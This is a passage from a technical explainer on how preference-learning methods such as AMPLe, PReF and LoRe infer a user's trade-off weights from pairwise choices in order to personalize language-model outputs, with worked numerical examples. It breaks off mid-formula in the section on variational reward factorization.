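# Inferring a user's trade-off weights to choose a point on a preference front

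## Reward dimensions, preference fronts and a user's weights

The large language models behind chat assistants learn much of how they answer from human judgments. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a single score. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. If one user likes a formal answer and another likes a casual answer to the same question, a shared reward model rates the two answers about equally and serves neither user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives this failure as the reason for modelling people individually.

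In multi-objective alignment, developers score several qualities separately, train a system that can balance them in many ways, and leave the choice of balance until after training. A short list of numbers, one per quality, then sets the balance for a given person, but finding those numbers is a separate problem.

### Outcomes, fronts and weights

A reward dimension is one scored quality of an output, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity. The score may come from a reward model or from an ordinary metric. Some experiments use only two dimensions, while Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, used 29 for summaries of radiology reports. Together the scores form an outcome vector,

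r = (r₁, r₂, …, rₖ),

with one entry for each of the k dimensions. A single answer has an outcome vector. So does a policy, the field's term for a system's whole rule for producing outputs, and there the entries are average scores over many prompts.

One outcome vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and strictly better on at least one. Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, illustrate this with four cars compared on price and top speed. A BMW at 50,000 euros and 210 km/h dominates a Lincoln at 60,000 euros and 130 km/h, so a buyer who cares only about price and speed has no reason to choose the Lincoln. Nothing dominates the BMW, the Ferrari (100,000 euros, 232 km/h) or the VW Beetle (3,000 euros, 120 km/h). These three make up the Pareto front, or preference front, which is the set of attainable outcome vectors that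 cannot be improved on one dimension without a loss on another. If the buyer also wants a big car, the eight-metre Lincoln joins the front. When a dimension is added, cars already on the front generally stay there and others may join them, so a system with many reward dimensions can offer a user more options but also needs more weights from them.

The front narrows the choice without making it. A Beetle buyer and a Ferrari buyer can both be right. On the simplest account they differ in their trade-off weights, which are non-negative numbers, one per dimension, with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ = 1. A user's value for an outcome is then the weighted sum, also known as linear scalarization:

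U(r) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ.

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, give the example of a household robot whose reward dimensions are time efficiency, exploration of the house, and safety. They propose weights of (0, 0.3, 0.7) for a search at midnight near a sleeping child, and (1, 0, 0) for an owner in a hurry. When every weight is positive, the outcome with the highest weighted sum lies on the front, because any outcome that dominated it would have a higher sum. This does not establish that every point on the front is best for some set of weights.

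Weights also depend on units. If one reward model gives scores from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, equal weights will usually let the first dominate the total, so Shen and colleagues subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation before applying weights. Sign conventions differ too. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe a user by a direction, a vector whose squared entries sum to one, and they allow negative entries. Their vector (0.8, −0.6) over helpfulness and verbosity describes someone who likes helpful answers and dislikes long ones. If brevity is counted as the negative of verbosity and the entries are rescaled to sum to one, the same person has trade-off weights of about 0.57 on helpfulness and 0.43 on brevity.

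### How a trained system takes in weights

A developer can make a system accept a weight vector in several ways. One is to train a separate policy for each vector, which takes a lot of computation. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) did this for a baseline in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, and eleven vectors took about 102 hours of graphics-processor time. It takes less computation to train one model per reward dimension and average the models' parameters. The proportions in that average are the merge coefficients. Developers usually set them equal to the user's weights, although this doesn't guarantee that the merged model strikes the intended balance. A developer can also keep the single-reward models separate and mix their next-word probabilities during decoding, when text is produced piece by piece, but this requires running every model at every step. Finally, a single policy can take the weights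 as part of its input, provided that the developer varies them throughout training. Lee and colleagues write them into the prompt in plain English ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and needed about 9 hours. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, their model lists game animals if all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice about licences and local law at an even split, and refuses if all the weight is on harmlessness. All these designs need someone to supply the weights. A researcher who wants to draw the front can try a grid of them, but a person who opens an assistant has no such grid and has probably never thought of their preferences as percentages.

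Some systems take target scores instead of weights, such as 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity. Wang and colleagues object that the target may be unattainable. It may be impossible to write a very helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in a handful of words, and a system given such a target may produce uncontrolled output. Weights avoid this problem because they only rank the available outcomes.

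### Four settings of one assistant

In this made-up example, an assistant has four settings, each scored on two reward dimensions, thoroughness and brevity. If a user puts weight w on thoroughness, brevity has weight 1 − w, so w alone specifies the user's trade-off.

| Setting | Thoroughness | Brevity | Weighted sum | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7w | w is above 0.667 |
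| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.1w | w is between 0.429 and 0.667 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6w | w is below 0.429 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.74 − 0.26w | never |

The third column from the right holds the brevity scores. Substituting A's scores gives a weighted sum of 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w, and the other sums follow in the same way. A and B tie where 0.2 + 0.7w = 0.6 + 0.1w, so w = 2/3. B and C tie where 0.6 + 0.1w = 0.9 − 0.6w, so w = 3/7, or about 0.429. All four settings lie on the front because none dominates another, but D never has the highest weighted sum at any w.

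A user with w = 0.6 values B at 0.66, A at 0.62 and C at 0.54, and should get B, as should every other user with w between 0.429 and 0.667. With so few options, a rough estimate of w is enough unless the user's w is near a switching point. A system that can move smoothly along its front is more sensitive to errors in the estimate, because even a small change in the weights can change the answer slightly.

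### From weights to choices

Few people could report that their w is 0.6. Many could look at two answers and pick the one they like better. To learn anything about w from such a pairwise comparison, a researcher needs a rule that connects weights to choices, and the rule has to allow for people being inconsistent. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(user picks X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(X) − U(Y)] / τ)).

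The probability of picking X depends on how much better X is for this user, divided by τ, the choice noise or temperature. If τ is very large, every choice is close to a coin toss. If it is very small, the user almost always picks the option with the higher weighted sum. For the user with w = 0.6, B beats C by 0.12. With τ = 0.1, the chance of picking B is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.77. The same user, with the same weights, therefore picks C nearly one time in four.

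This formula depends only on the ratio of weights to noise, so doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. Shen and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to one. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) leaves the user's coefficients unconstrained and drops τ. A more decisive user then has larger coefficients, so the coefficients mix what a person cares about with how consistently they choose.

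*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) treats answers as consistent and noise-free so that it needs very few of them. On that assumption, a user who picks B over C must have w above 0.429, and no later answer can change that conclusion. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same pick only makes such weights more probable. Assuming no noise narrows the range of w faster, but one careless click can rule out the user's true weight.

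### Where the missing weights could come from

One approach infers the weights from a user's choices. The system shows the user pairs of outputs, records which one they pick in each pair, and looks for weights that would make those picks likely. Shen and colleagues argue that people find comparing outputs more natural than stating numbers. They fix the reward dimensions in advance and use the estimated weights directly in a merged model, with no training for the individual user. Shenfeld and colleagues instead learn the dimensions from the choices of many earlier users, and say that 10 to 20 questions are then enough to estimate a new user's weights.

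A system can instead infer the weights from a user's words. Hwang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a description of the robot's task, definitions of the objectives and six worked examples from human experts, and had it turn a user's instruction into a weight vector. Someone who mentions a sleeping child implies a high weight on avoiding collisions without naming safety, and a language model can use general knowledge to infer that weight. Pădurean and colleagues doubt that explicit text is a good source of preferences, because they think a complex taste is hard to put into words and the result is imprecise.

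Both routes usually assume that a person's values are a weighted sum. Hwang and colleagues state this assumption and a second one, that preferences stay constant over time. Both assumptions have critics.

Emmerich and Deutz show that a weighted sum cannot represent some preferences. A car buyer may care a good deal about speed up to 180 km/h and hardly at all beyond it, and may reject any car that falls below some minimum, however cheap. No constant weight on speed can reproduce this. They describe utility functions, which can take any form and assign each outcome a value for one user. Examples include products of scores and formulas that add a bonus for the worst-served criterion. Learning such a function requires more data than learning k weights, but it can represent a person who wants a balanced result for its own sake.

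The assumption that a user's weights stay constant is the easier one to doubt, since people want different things from an assistant on different days. Wang and colleagues note that the importance of each objective may change over time. A system also generally does not know a user's weights before interacting with that user, as Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Souping*. They train single-reward policies beforehand and learn the mixture online from user feedback, so the system can keep revising its estimate.

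Some methods do without weights over named rewards. Pădurean and colleagues generate a pool of 20 or 40 responses to the user's request, run a few comparisons, and return the response that comes out best. Their method uses weights over the coordinates of a numerical embedding (a list of numbers that encodes a text or image), which people aren't meant to read. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes a method that selects among six fixed prompts, each of which gives the model a different persona. The user picks between two answers to each question, and earlier users' choices help the method select for the next person. These methods are appealing because users can get a good answer without deciding in advance that they care about thoroughness and brevity, but users lose a labeled control they could adjust.

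### Four disputes

The oldest disagreement is over whether there is a weight vector that leads to the point a person wants. Wang and colleagues hold that weighted sums can cover a significant area of the front. Emmerich and Deutz call the method problematic when the front's shape is unknown beforehand.

Researchers also disagree about whether users are best served by making choices, giving a description, or having a model trained directly on their answers. Estimation error alone can't settle this, because a method can recover weights accurately and still give people outputs they like less.

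Shenfeld and colleagues speak of 10 to 20 answers, while the headline results of Shen and colleagues rest on 100 comparisons per simulated user. In either case, we can conclude little from the count alone, because the pairs must also differ in the dimensions being weighted. If every pair differs in thoroughness but hardly at all in humour, a hundred answers will reveal next to nothing about the weight on humour.

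The last dispute is about how much a wrong weight estimate harms the user. Even with the four-setting assistant, errors of the same size can have different effects. For the user at 0.6, an estimate of 0.5 does no harm because the assistant still selects B. An estimate of 0.7 makes it select A, which this user values at 0.62, compared with 0.66 for B.

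## Fitting weights to a person's pairwise choices

One reason to learn weights from choices is that comparing two answers is easier than stating numbers. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) argues that written instructions are a tedious substitute, because users have to restate their preferences consistently in every prompt. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) argues for comparisons in robotics because people cannot reliably rate a robot's action numerically and are often poor at demonstrating a better one.

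The other argument is geometric. On the weighted-sum account, a user with weights w prefers option X to option Y exactly when w · Δr is positive, where Δr is X's outcome vector minus Y's. Each question therefore makes a straight cut through the space of possible weights, and a noise-free answer shows which side the user is on. In the four-setting example, comparing B with C cuts the range of w at 0.429. With three reward dimensions, the possible weights fill a triangle and each question draws a line across it. If every question halved the remaining space, ten answers would leave about a thousandth of the original. An answer to a two-way question supplies at most one bit of information, so the choice of questions matters a good deal.

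### Earlier work in planning, marketing and robotics

The idea is much older than language models. In *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, Zionts and Wallenius (1976) wanted to help a decision maker choose among plans with several objectives. They assumed that this person had an implicit linear utility but could not write it down, so they asked yes-or-no questions about whether particular trade-offs were attractive. They proved that the procedure converges. A later extension, *Interactive multicriteria linear programming*, explains that each answer becomes a constraint on the weights, and that these constraints can contradict each other if the person's real utility is curved. The procedure then has to drop some of the constraints, which loses information. A careful person can therefore give contradictory answers if their values are not a weighted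 sum.

Market researchers developed a similar method called adaptive conjoint analysis, in which a computer picks the next pair of product descriptions based on a respondent's earlier answers. Olivier Toubia and co-authors represented the weights still compatible with those answers as a polyhedron and looked for questions that would shrink it fastest.

In 2017, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues brought the approach to robotics in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*. They used a probability distribution over the possible weights, so an answer makes some weights less probable without ruling them out. Their algorithm also constructs the two trajectories that the person compares. In simulated driving, it converged faster than methods that lacked either the active choice of questions or the construction of new ones.

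### The likelihood of a set of answers

Suppose a user has answered n comparisons, and let Δrᵢ be the outcome vector of the option they chose in comparison i minus that of the option they rejected. Under the Bradley–Terry model the chance of that choice is σ(w · Δrᵢ / τ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If the answers are independent once the weights are fixed, their probabilities multiply:

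L(w) = σ(w · Δr₁ / τ) × σ(w · Δr₂ / τ) × … × σ(w · Δrₙ / τ).

The likelihood is the probability of the whole record of answers if w were the user's true weights. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the w that makes this probability largest.

Take the four-setting assistant with τ = 0.1, and a user who picks B over A and then B over C. B's advantage over A is 0.4 − 0.6w, and its advantage over C is 0.7w − 0.3, so

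L(w) = σ(4 − 6w) × σ(7w − 3).

At w = 0.2, the first factor is 0.94 and the second is 0.17, so the likelihood is 0.16. At w = 0.9, the factors are 0.20 and 0.96, so it is 0.19. The likelihood peaks at about 0.47, near w = 0.56, which is a decent estimate for the user in the earlier example, whose w is 0.6.

The same procedure gives a poor estimate from a single choice. The likelihood of "B over A" alone is σ(4 − 6w), which increases as w decreases, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is w = 0. That estimate implies that someone who once preferred a moderately long answer to a very long one cares only about brevity.

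A prior is the usual protection. Before the first question, the researcher assigns a probability p(w) to every weight vector; a uniform prior treats them all as equally probable. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × L(w).

With a uniform prior, the posterior peaks where the likelihood does, so the benefit comes from using the whole distribution. After "B over A", the peak is still at zero, but the posterior mean of w is 0.37 because many larger weights remain nearly as plausible. The spread of the posterior also measures the uncertainty about w, which a method for choosing the next question needs.

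With more than a few dimensions, researchers can't compute the posterior exactly, so they sample from it. They usually use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk over weight vectors. In its simplest form, it proposes a new vector at each step, always moves there if the posterior is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Oh and colleagues discard the first 50,000 steps and keep every tenth vector after that.

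### Choosing the next question

Active query selection needs a score for questions that nobody has asked yet. Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal. When an answer arrives, each weight vector keeps only a share of its probability, equal to the chance that a user with those weights would have given that answer. The rest is removed, until the distribution is rescaled to sum to one. Bıyık and Sadigh write the rule as

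choose the pair that maximizes min{ E[1 − P(X chosen | w)], E[1 − P(Y chosen | w)] },

where E averages over the current distribution of w. The minimum guards against the less helpful answer. Since the two choice probabilities sum to one, the score is highest when the system's own forecast of the answer is even, 50 to 50.

The rule is greedy, meaning that it looks only one question ahead. Leaving aside errors from sampling and optimization, it is still guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy if it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. With about three times as many questions, for example, it removes at least 95% as much volume.

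The guarantee concerns volume, which is a poor measure of how much has been learned about w. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest score. Every user, whatever their weights, answers it at random, so the forecast is exactly even and the score reaches its maximum, although the answer gives no information about w. They add that volume removal works in practice because the optimization is hard, so the search tends to stop at a more useful question before it reaches the best-scoring one.

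Questions short of that extreme can be nearly as bad. If a household robot's owner is known only to prefer a speed between 0 and 10 m/s, asking whether they would rather have 4.9 or 5.1 m/s splits the range evenly. The answer would eliminate half the range if the owner could always tell the two speeds apart, but a real owner can't see the difference.

Bıyık and colleagues propose information gain instead, the expected fall in uncertainty about w. They rewrite it in a form that separates two kinds of doubt:

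information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and equals 1 for a fair coin toss. The first term measures the system's uncertainty about the user's answer. The second measures how unsure a user who knew their own weights perfectly would be. A good question has a high first term and a low second term. If the two options are identical, both terms equal one bit, so the gain is zero.

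The assistant from the example shows the two rules coming apart. With a uniform prior and τ = 0.1, the scores for three possible opening questions are:

| Question | Forecast of the answer | Volume removed (worst case) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against an identical C | 50 : 50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| C against D | 48 : 52 | 0.48 | 0.14 bits |
| A against C | 46 : 54 | 0.46 | 0.63 bits |

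Volume removal ranks the useless question first and, among real pairs, ranks C against D highest. Those two settings differ in value by at most 0.18 for any user, so most answers would be close to guesses. Information gain ranks A against C first, where the difference can reach 0.7 and most users would have a clear favourite.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules on people, 15 in simulated driving and ball-tossing tasks and 12 with a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. In all three tasks they rated the information-gain questions easier. In driving and tossing they also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot derived from those answers. The groups were small, and the researchers had first asked participants to rank the features in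 plain language to make their answers more consistent, which an ordinary user of an assistant would not have done. The result is still stronger evidence than simulated accuracy, because people judged the outcome as well as the questions.

That work also introduced an optional third button, "About Equal". The probability that a user presses it depends on a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive. With δ = 1, a user facing two equally good options presses it about 46% of the time. Adding the button means that identical pairs no longer maximize volume removal. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with it, though choosing questions by information gain still led to faster learning than volume removal. The second addition was a stopping rule. Each question carries a penalty, for example for the user's time, and the system stops when no remaining question's expected information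 outweighs its penalty. If the system scores questions by information gain, this is provably the right time to stop.

### AMPLe

Oh and colleagues adapt this method to language models and call the result AMPLe (Active Multi-dimensional Preference Learning). In earlier work on robots, Hwang and colleagues also fitted weights to comparisons, but they chose the questions at random. AMPLe selects its questions and uses a different update.

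They describe choice noise by a reliability β, which is 1/τ in the notation used so far, so a user who never errs has β = ∞. Let Δr be the first response's outcome vector minus the second's, and let y be +1 if the user picks the first response and −1 otherwise. Each answer multiplies the probability of every weight vector by

(1 − 2γ) σ(y β ⟨w, Δr⟩) + γ,

where ⟨w, Δr⟩ is the weighted sum of the differences and γ is a number between 0 and 0.5. With γ = 0 and a finite β this is the ordinary Bayesian update. AMPLe sets β to infinity and γ above zero. The logistic curve then becomes a step, and the formula can take only two values: weights that agree with the answer are multiplied by 1 − γ, and weights that disagree by γ. In effect γ is an assumed error rate, the same for every question. Because it is not zero, one careless click cannot rule out the user's true weights for good.

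AMPLe starts from a uniform prior. In each round it searches a pool of response pairs for the one whose forecast is closest to 50-50, asks the user which response they prefer, and applies the two-valued update. Its estimate is the weight vector with the highest posterior probability. Usually many vectors tie, and AMPLe picks one of them at random. For two of their tasks, Oh and colleagues built the pool by generating 320 responses to a request under random weights and sampling 1,000 pairs from them. In their simulations, AMPLe recovered the weights with fewer answers than versions that used random questions or the ordinary update.

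We apply the update to the four-setting assistant, with γ = 0.1 and the same two answers as before. The uniform prior gives each setting a probability equal to the width of its range of w.

| Best setting | Before any answer | After "B over A" | After "B over C" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (w above 0.667) | 33% | 5% | 11% |
| B (w from 0.429 to 0.667) | 24% | 34% | 74% |
| C (w below 0.429) | 43% | 61% | 15% |

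Choosing B over A is consistent with every w below 0.667, so the update multiplies the probabilities of the ranges where B and C win by 0.9 and that of the range where A wins by 0.1, then rescales the total to 100%. Choosing B over C is consistent with every w above 0.429, so the second update multiplies the probabilities for A and B by 0.9 and that for C by 0.1. Before rescaling, the two choices together multiply B's probability by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and each of the others by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. After rescaling, B's probability has risen from 24% to 74%.

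The ordinary update with τ = 0.1 treats the same answers as much weaker evidence. It puts only 39% probability on the range where B wins, because it allows for the chance that someone slightly outside that range would have picked B anyway. Which figure is correct depends on how the user makes errors. AMPLe's 74% is correct if the user errs on one question in ten however close the options are. If errors become more common as the options get closer, as the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 0.1 predicts, 39% is correct and AMPLe is overconfident.

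### Can the ordinary update fail to converge?

Oh and colleagues justify their change with a theorem. In its informal version, an ordinary update with a finite β and randomly sampled questions is not guaranteed to reach the user's true weights, however many questions the user answers. This seems to be a serious problem for the standard method and for much of the work described above.

The formal result is narrower. Convergence is not guaranteed for some combination of user reliability, true weights and question pool, and the proof constructs an example. The user's weights are (0.1, 0.9), and this user never makes a mistake, so the true reliability is infinite. The update assumes β = 1. Nearly all the questions in the pool have Δr = (−1, 0), meaning the second response is better on the first dimension and equal on the other. One question has Δr = (−4, 1).

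The user always picks the second response on the common kind of question, but the update assumes a person who chooses noisily. Someone with β = 1 and a weight of 0.1 on the first dimension would pick the second response only 52.5% of the time, so an unbroken run of such picks counts as evidence of a much larger weight. Under this likelihood, a ratio of nineteen common questions to one of the other kind is enough to push the estimate to (1, 0), almost the reverse of the true weights. Further answers in the same proportions reinforce this error.

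This result depends on the assumed β being wrong. If the user had β = 1, they would pick the second response about 52.5% of the time, and the weight that best explains this frequency is 0.1. With the correct noise level, maximum likelihood converges to the true weights, provided that different weight vectors give different choice probabilities on the questions asked. The theorem therefore shows that the ordinary update can fail when the assumed noise level is wrong, but it gives no reason to think the update fails when that level is right.

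That is still a problem, since nobody knows a new user's reliability in advance. In a test with perfectly reliable simulated users, Oh and colleagues found that the ordinary update's accuracy depended on the assumed β, which they varied from 5 to 1, while AMPLe's hardly changed for γ between 0.1 and 0.3. Other remedies don't require abandoning the logistic curve. Bıyık and colleagues note that a system can learn the noise level along with the weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues' unconstrained coefficients account for it automatically.

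The step-shaped update also discards the information in how often a user slips. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that frequency shows how much a dimension matters to them: a person who picks the worse response 47% of the time hardly cares about the difference. In the proof, every user with any weight on the first dimension should give the same answer to the common questions, so those questions provide no information under AMPLe's update. Only the remaining question does, and its answer narrows the first weight to between 0 and 0.2. Oh and colleagues mistakenly give the expected distance between AMPLe's estimate and the truth as zero. A uniform draw from that range misses the true weights by about 0.07 on average, and more answers cannot reduce this because the pool has only one informative question. This is far below the ordinary update's error of about 1.27, but the estimate still doesn't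 converge to the exact weights.

### The conditions for AMPLe's own guarantee

AMPLe's second theorem is about the algorithm's convergence. The cuts made by the questions in the pool divide the space of weights into cells, and no answer can distinguish two weight vectors in the same cell. The theorem assumes that every cell is narrower than some distance ε, that the true weights lie inside a cell and not on a cut, and that the algorithm considers one representative vector per cell. It also requires γ to exceed γ*, the user's error rate on the hardest question in the pool. If these conditions hold, the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε stays below a bound that is less than one and falls with every answer.

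For the proof, Oh and colleagues cite a theorem in Nowak's *Noisy Generalized Binary Search* (2009), which studies how to identify a rule from yes-or-no answers that are sometimes wrong. They add that the bound goes to zero, but the theorem states only that it decreases, and a decreasing sequence can level off well above zero. Nowak also warns that progress may become slow once one candidate holds most of the probability, because the answer to every available question is then nearly certain and asking teaches little. To guarantee that errors vanish exponentially fast, he changes the selection rule so that it sometimes picks at random between two neighbouring questions with opposite predicted answers, but AMPLe uses the unchanged rule. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed the speed of convergence, and conjecture that it is exponential.

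The condition on γ is hard to meet. In the worked example, a user with w = 0.6 and τ = 0.1 values B above A by only 0.04 and picks the wrong one about 40% of the time, so the theorem requires γ to be above 0.4. With γ = 0.45, the same two answers raise B's probability from 24% to only 28%. In the summarization task of Oh and colleagues, simulated users with a reliability of 5 answered 23% of questions wrongly on average, and those with a reliability of 1 answered 43% wrongly. The 43% average is above the highest γ in their sensitivity test, and γ*, the error rate on the worst question, is at least as high as the average. They chose the true weights so that many cuts passed close by, which makes near-ties common.

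AMPLe performed well in noisy simulations anyway. This is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. As long as a user is right more often than wrong on each question, whenever the true weight vector and another predict different answers, the user's answer favours the true one on average, whatever γ is. Setting γ too low mainly makes the system overconfident early on, which matters most for a user who answers only a few questions.

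AMPLe can pick questions that are hard to answer because it sets β to infinity. Its forecast of the user's answer then depends only on where the question cuts the remaining weights, not on how much the two responses differ. Two nearly identical summaries can therefore rank first if they split those weights evenly. Switching to information gain would not help if the assumed error rate is γ for every question. The user's own uncertainty would then be the same for each one, and the two rules would rank all questions identically. In the four-setting example, AMPLe's rule would choose C against D first, which information gain under the Bradley–Terry model ranks well below A against C. A designer who wants easy questions therefore needs a finite β when choosing them, even if the update after each answer uses the step function.

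## Using other people's choices to learn a newcomer's weights faster

AMPLe starts from a uniform prior, so it learns each newcomer's weights without using earlier users' choices. If people's tastes differ mainly in a few respects, such as formality and length, a developer with thousands of earlier users can identify those respects from their choices, and a newcomer's answers then only have to determine a few numbers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a reward model trained on one person's answers alone needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance, and they reported that using other people's data gave a 25-fold reduction in the data needed.

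Earlier users can supply the reward dimensions that a newcomer's weights apply to, as well as a first guess at the weights. The best-known methods, PReF and LoRe, take only the dimensions from earlier users.

### PReF

PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, starts from a table with a row for each earlier user and a column for each comparison. An entry is 1 if the user picked the first response and 0 if they picked the second.

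In a small made-up example, such a table records six people's answers to the same four questions, each offering a formal answer and a casual one. Three people always pick the formal answer and the other three always pick the casual one. If we write +1 for picking the first answer and −1 for the second, ten numbers reproduce all 24 entries: one per person (+1 for formal tastes, −1 for casual) and one per question (+1 if the formal answer comes first, −1 if it comes second). Each entry is the product of its person's number and its question's number. If a seventh person fits the pattern, we can predict their other three answers from one.

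Real tables need several numbers per person, and real choices are noisy. PReF therefore models the chance that user i picks the first response in comparison m as

P = σ(λᵢ · Δφₘ),

where λᵢ holds the user's coefficients and Δφₘ holds the differences between the two responses on J base rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the previous section, except that the scores are now unknown as well as the weights. With both unknown, a search can get stuck in many poor solutions. PReF deals with this in four steps.

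1. It applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to the table. SVD approximates a table by a sum of a few products like the one in the example, strongest pattern first. The J strongest give a rough guess at every user's coefficients and every comparison's scores.
2. It trains a neural network to reproduce those scores from the text, so that the network can also score responses no earlier user has seen.
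3. It adjusts the network and the coefficients together to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, with a penalty on large coefficients.
4. For a newcomer, it freezes the network and fits only λ. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution.

When Shenfeld and colleagues left out the SVD initialization or the penalty, results varied more between training runs. They used eight base rewards on one dataset and six on another. On the second dataset, using more than six helped little with 40 answers per user.

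PReF picks a newcomer's questions with a rule from the study of logistic bandits, problems in which a program learns from yes-or-no feedback while choosing what to try. It keeps a running total of what past questions have revealed,

H = Σ p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ + βI,

where p is the predicted chance of picking the first response, β is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The next question is the pair with the largest value of √(Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ), which measures how far the user's preference between the two responses could still be from the current estimate.

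Suppose there are two base rewards, β is 0.1, and the user has answered four evenly balanced questions whose responses differed by 1 on the first base reward only. The total is 1.1 for the first base reward and 0.1 for the second. Another question like those four scores 0.95, while a question whose responses differ by 1 on the second base reward only scores 3.16, so PReF chooses the latter. A question with two identical responses scores zero, so this rule avoids the useless questions that volume removal can favour. In the experiments, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

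### How good is the evidence for ten answers?

Shenfeld and colleagues state in their abstract that ten answers are enough, but most of their evidence comes from simulated users. One dataset, Attributes, uses seven pairs of opposite traits, such as verbose and concise. Each of its 84 users is a language model told to prefer two of the traits. The other dataset draws on PRISM, a collection of feedback from about 1,500 people around the world, but a language model playing those people made the choices. On the PRISM users, a language-model judge preferred PReF's responses to unpersonalized ones 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. Responses that followed instructions the PRISM participants had written for themselves won 61.9% of the time.

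Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts and chose between two responses to each. PReF estimated the person's coefficients from the first 15 choices. For the last 15 prompts, one response was GPT-4o's default and the other was a revision of it, picked from a large pool to suit those coefficients. The volunteers didn't know about the switch. They chose the personalized response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. Some people chose it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

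That is a gain for real people, even though the base rewards were learned entirely from simulated ones. However, the volunteers never saw a revision picked for the average user or for somebody else, so some of the 67% could come from revising the answer, or from tastes that most of them shared, rather than from knowing each person's coefficients.

### LoRe

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler form of the same factorization. An existing reward model, which LoRe leaves unchanged, turns each prompt-response pair into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. LoRe learns a matrix that converts this embedding into B base rewards, and a weight vector for each user. "Low-rank" means that B is small; the developers tried values from 2 to 50.

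LoRe's weights are non-negative and sum to one, like the trade-off weights defined at the start, whereas PReF's coefficients can have any size or sign. LoRe learns from whatever comparisons a newcomer has already made and has no rule for choosing questions. It freezes the base rewards and finds the weights that make the newcomer's choices most likely.

Bose and colleagues reported that on PRISM, with fewer than four examples per newcomer, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of newcomers' other choices, against 61.0% for a single reward model shared by everyone. But Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies. They say LoRe's developers told them privately that a bug in the released data preparation had affected the numbers.

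### Borrowing a first guess as well

Neither method uses earlier users to guess a newcomer's likely weights. PReF's penalty pulls a newcomer's coefficients towards zero, which would mean the person has no preferences. LoRe's newcomer fit has no such pull, so one or two answers can push the estimate to an extreme, as "B over A" did in the four-setting example.

The remedy is to write a user's weights as a population average plus a personal deviation, and to penalize the deviation. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for image generation. In Bayesian terms, the population average and the penalty act as a prior.

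In the four-setting example, suppose earlier users' weights on thoroughness average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. After a newcomer picks B over A, the most probable weight is 0.58 rather than zero, and the assistant sensibly selects B. The same prior delays the right choice for an unusual user. Someone whose true weight is 0.2 should get C, but the estimate stays above the switching point of 0.429 until they have picked C over B five times in a row. Without the prior, one such pick would have been enough.

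Variational reward factorization (VRF), described in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, learns its use of the population during training. VRF represents each user as a Gaussian distribution in a 64-dimensional space. The centre μ represents the user's tastes and the width s represents how uncertain the system is about them. A network reads each of the newcomer's comparisons and produces a Gaussian for it, and VRF multiplies these together, which gives the more certain ones more influence. Each base reward k also has a Gaussian in this space, shared by all users. The newcomer's weight on it depends on how close the two are:

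wₖ ∝ exp(−dₖ² / τ_d), with dₖ² = (‖μ − μₖ‖² + ‖s − sₖ‖²) / 64.

Here τ_d is a fixed constant that sets how sharply the weights favour the nearest base rewards. The result is a single weight vector, so VRF does not keep a posterior over weights of the kind described in the previous section. Uncertainty comes in again when it predicts a choice:

P = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)),

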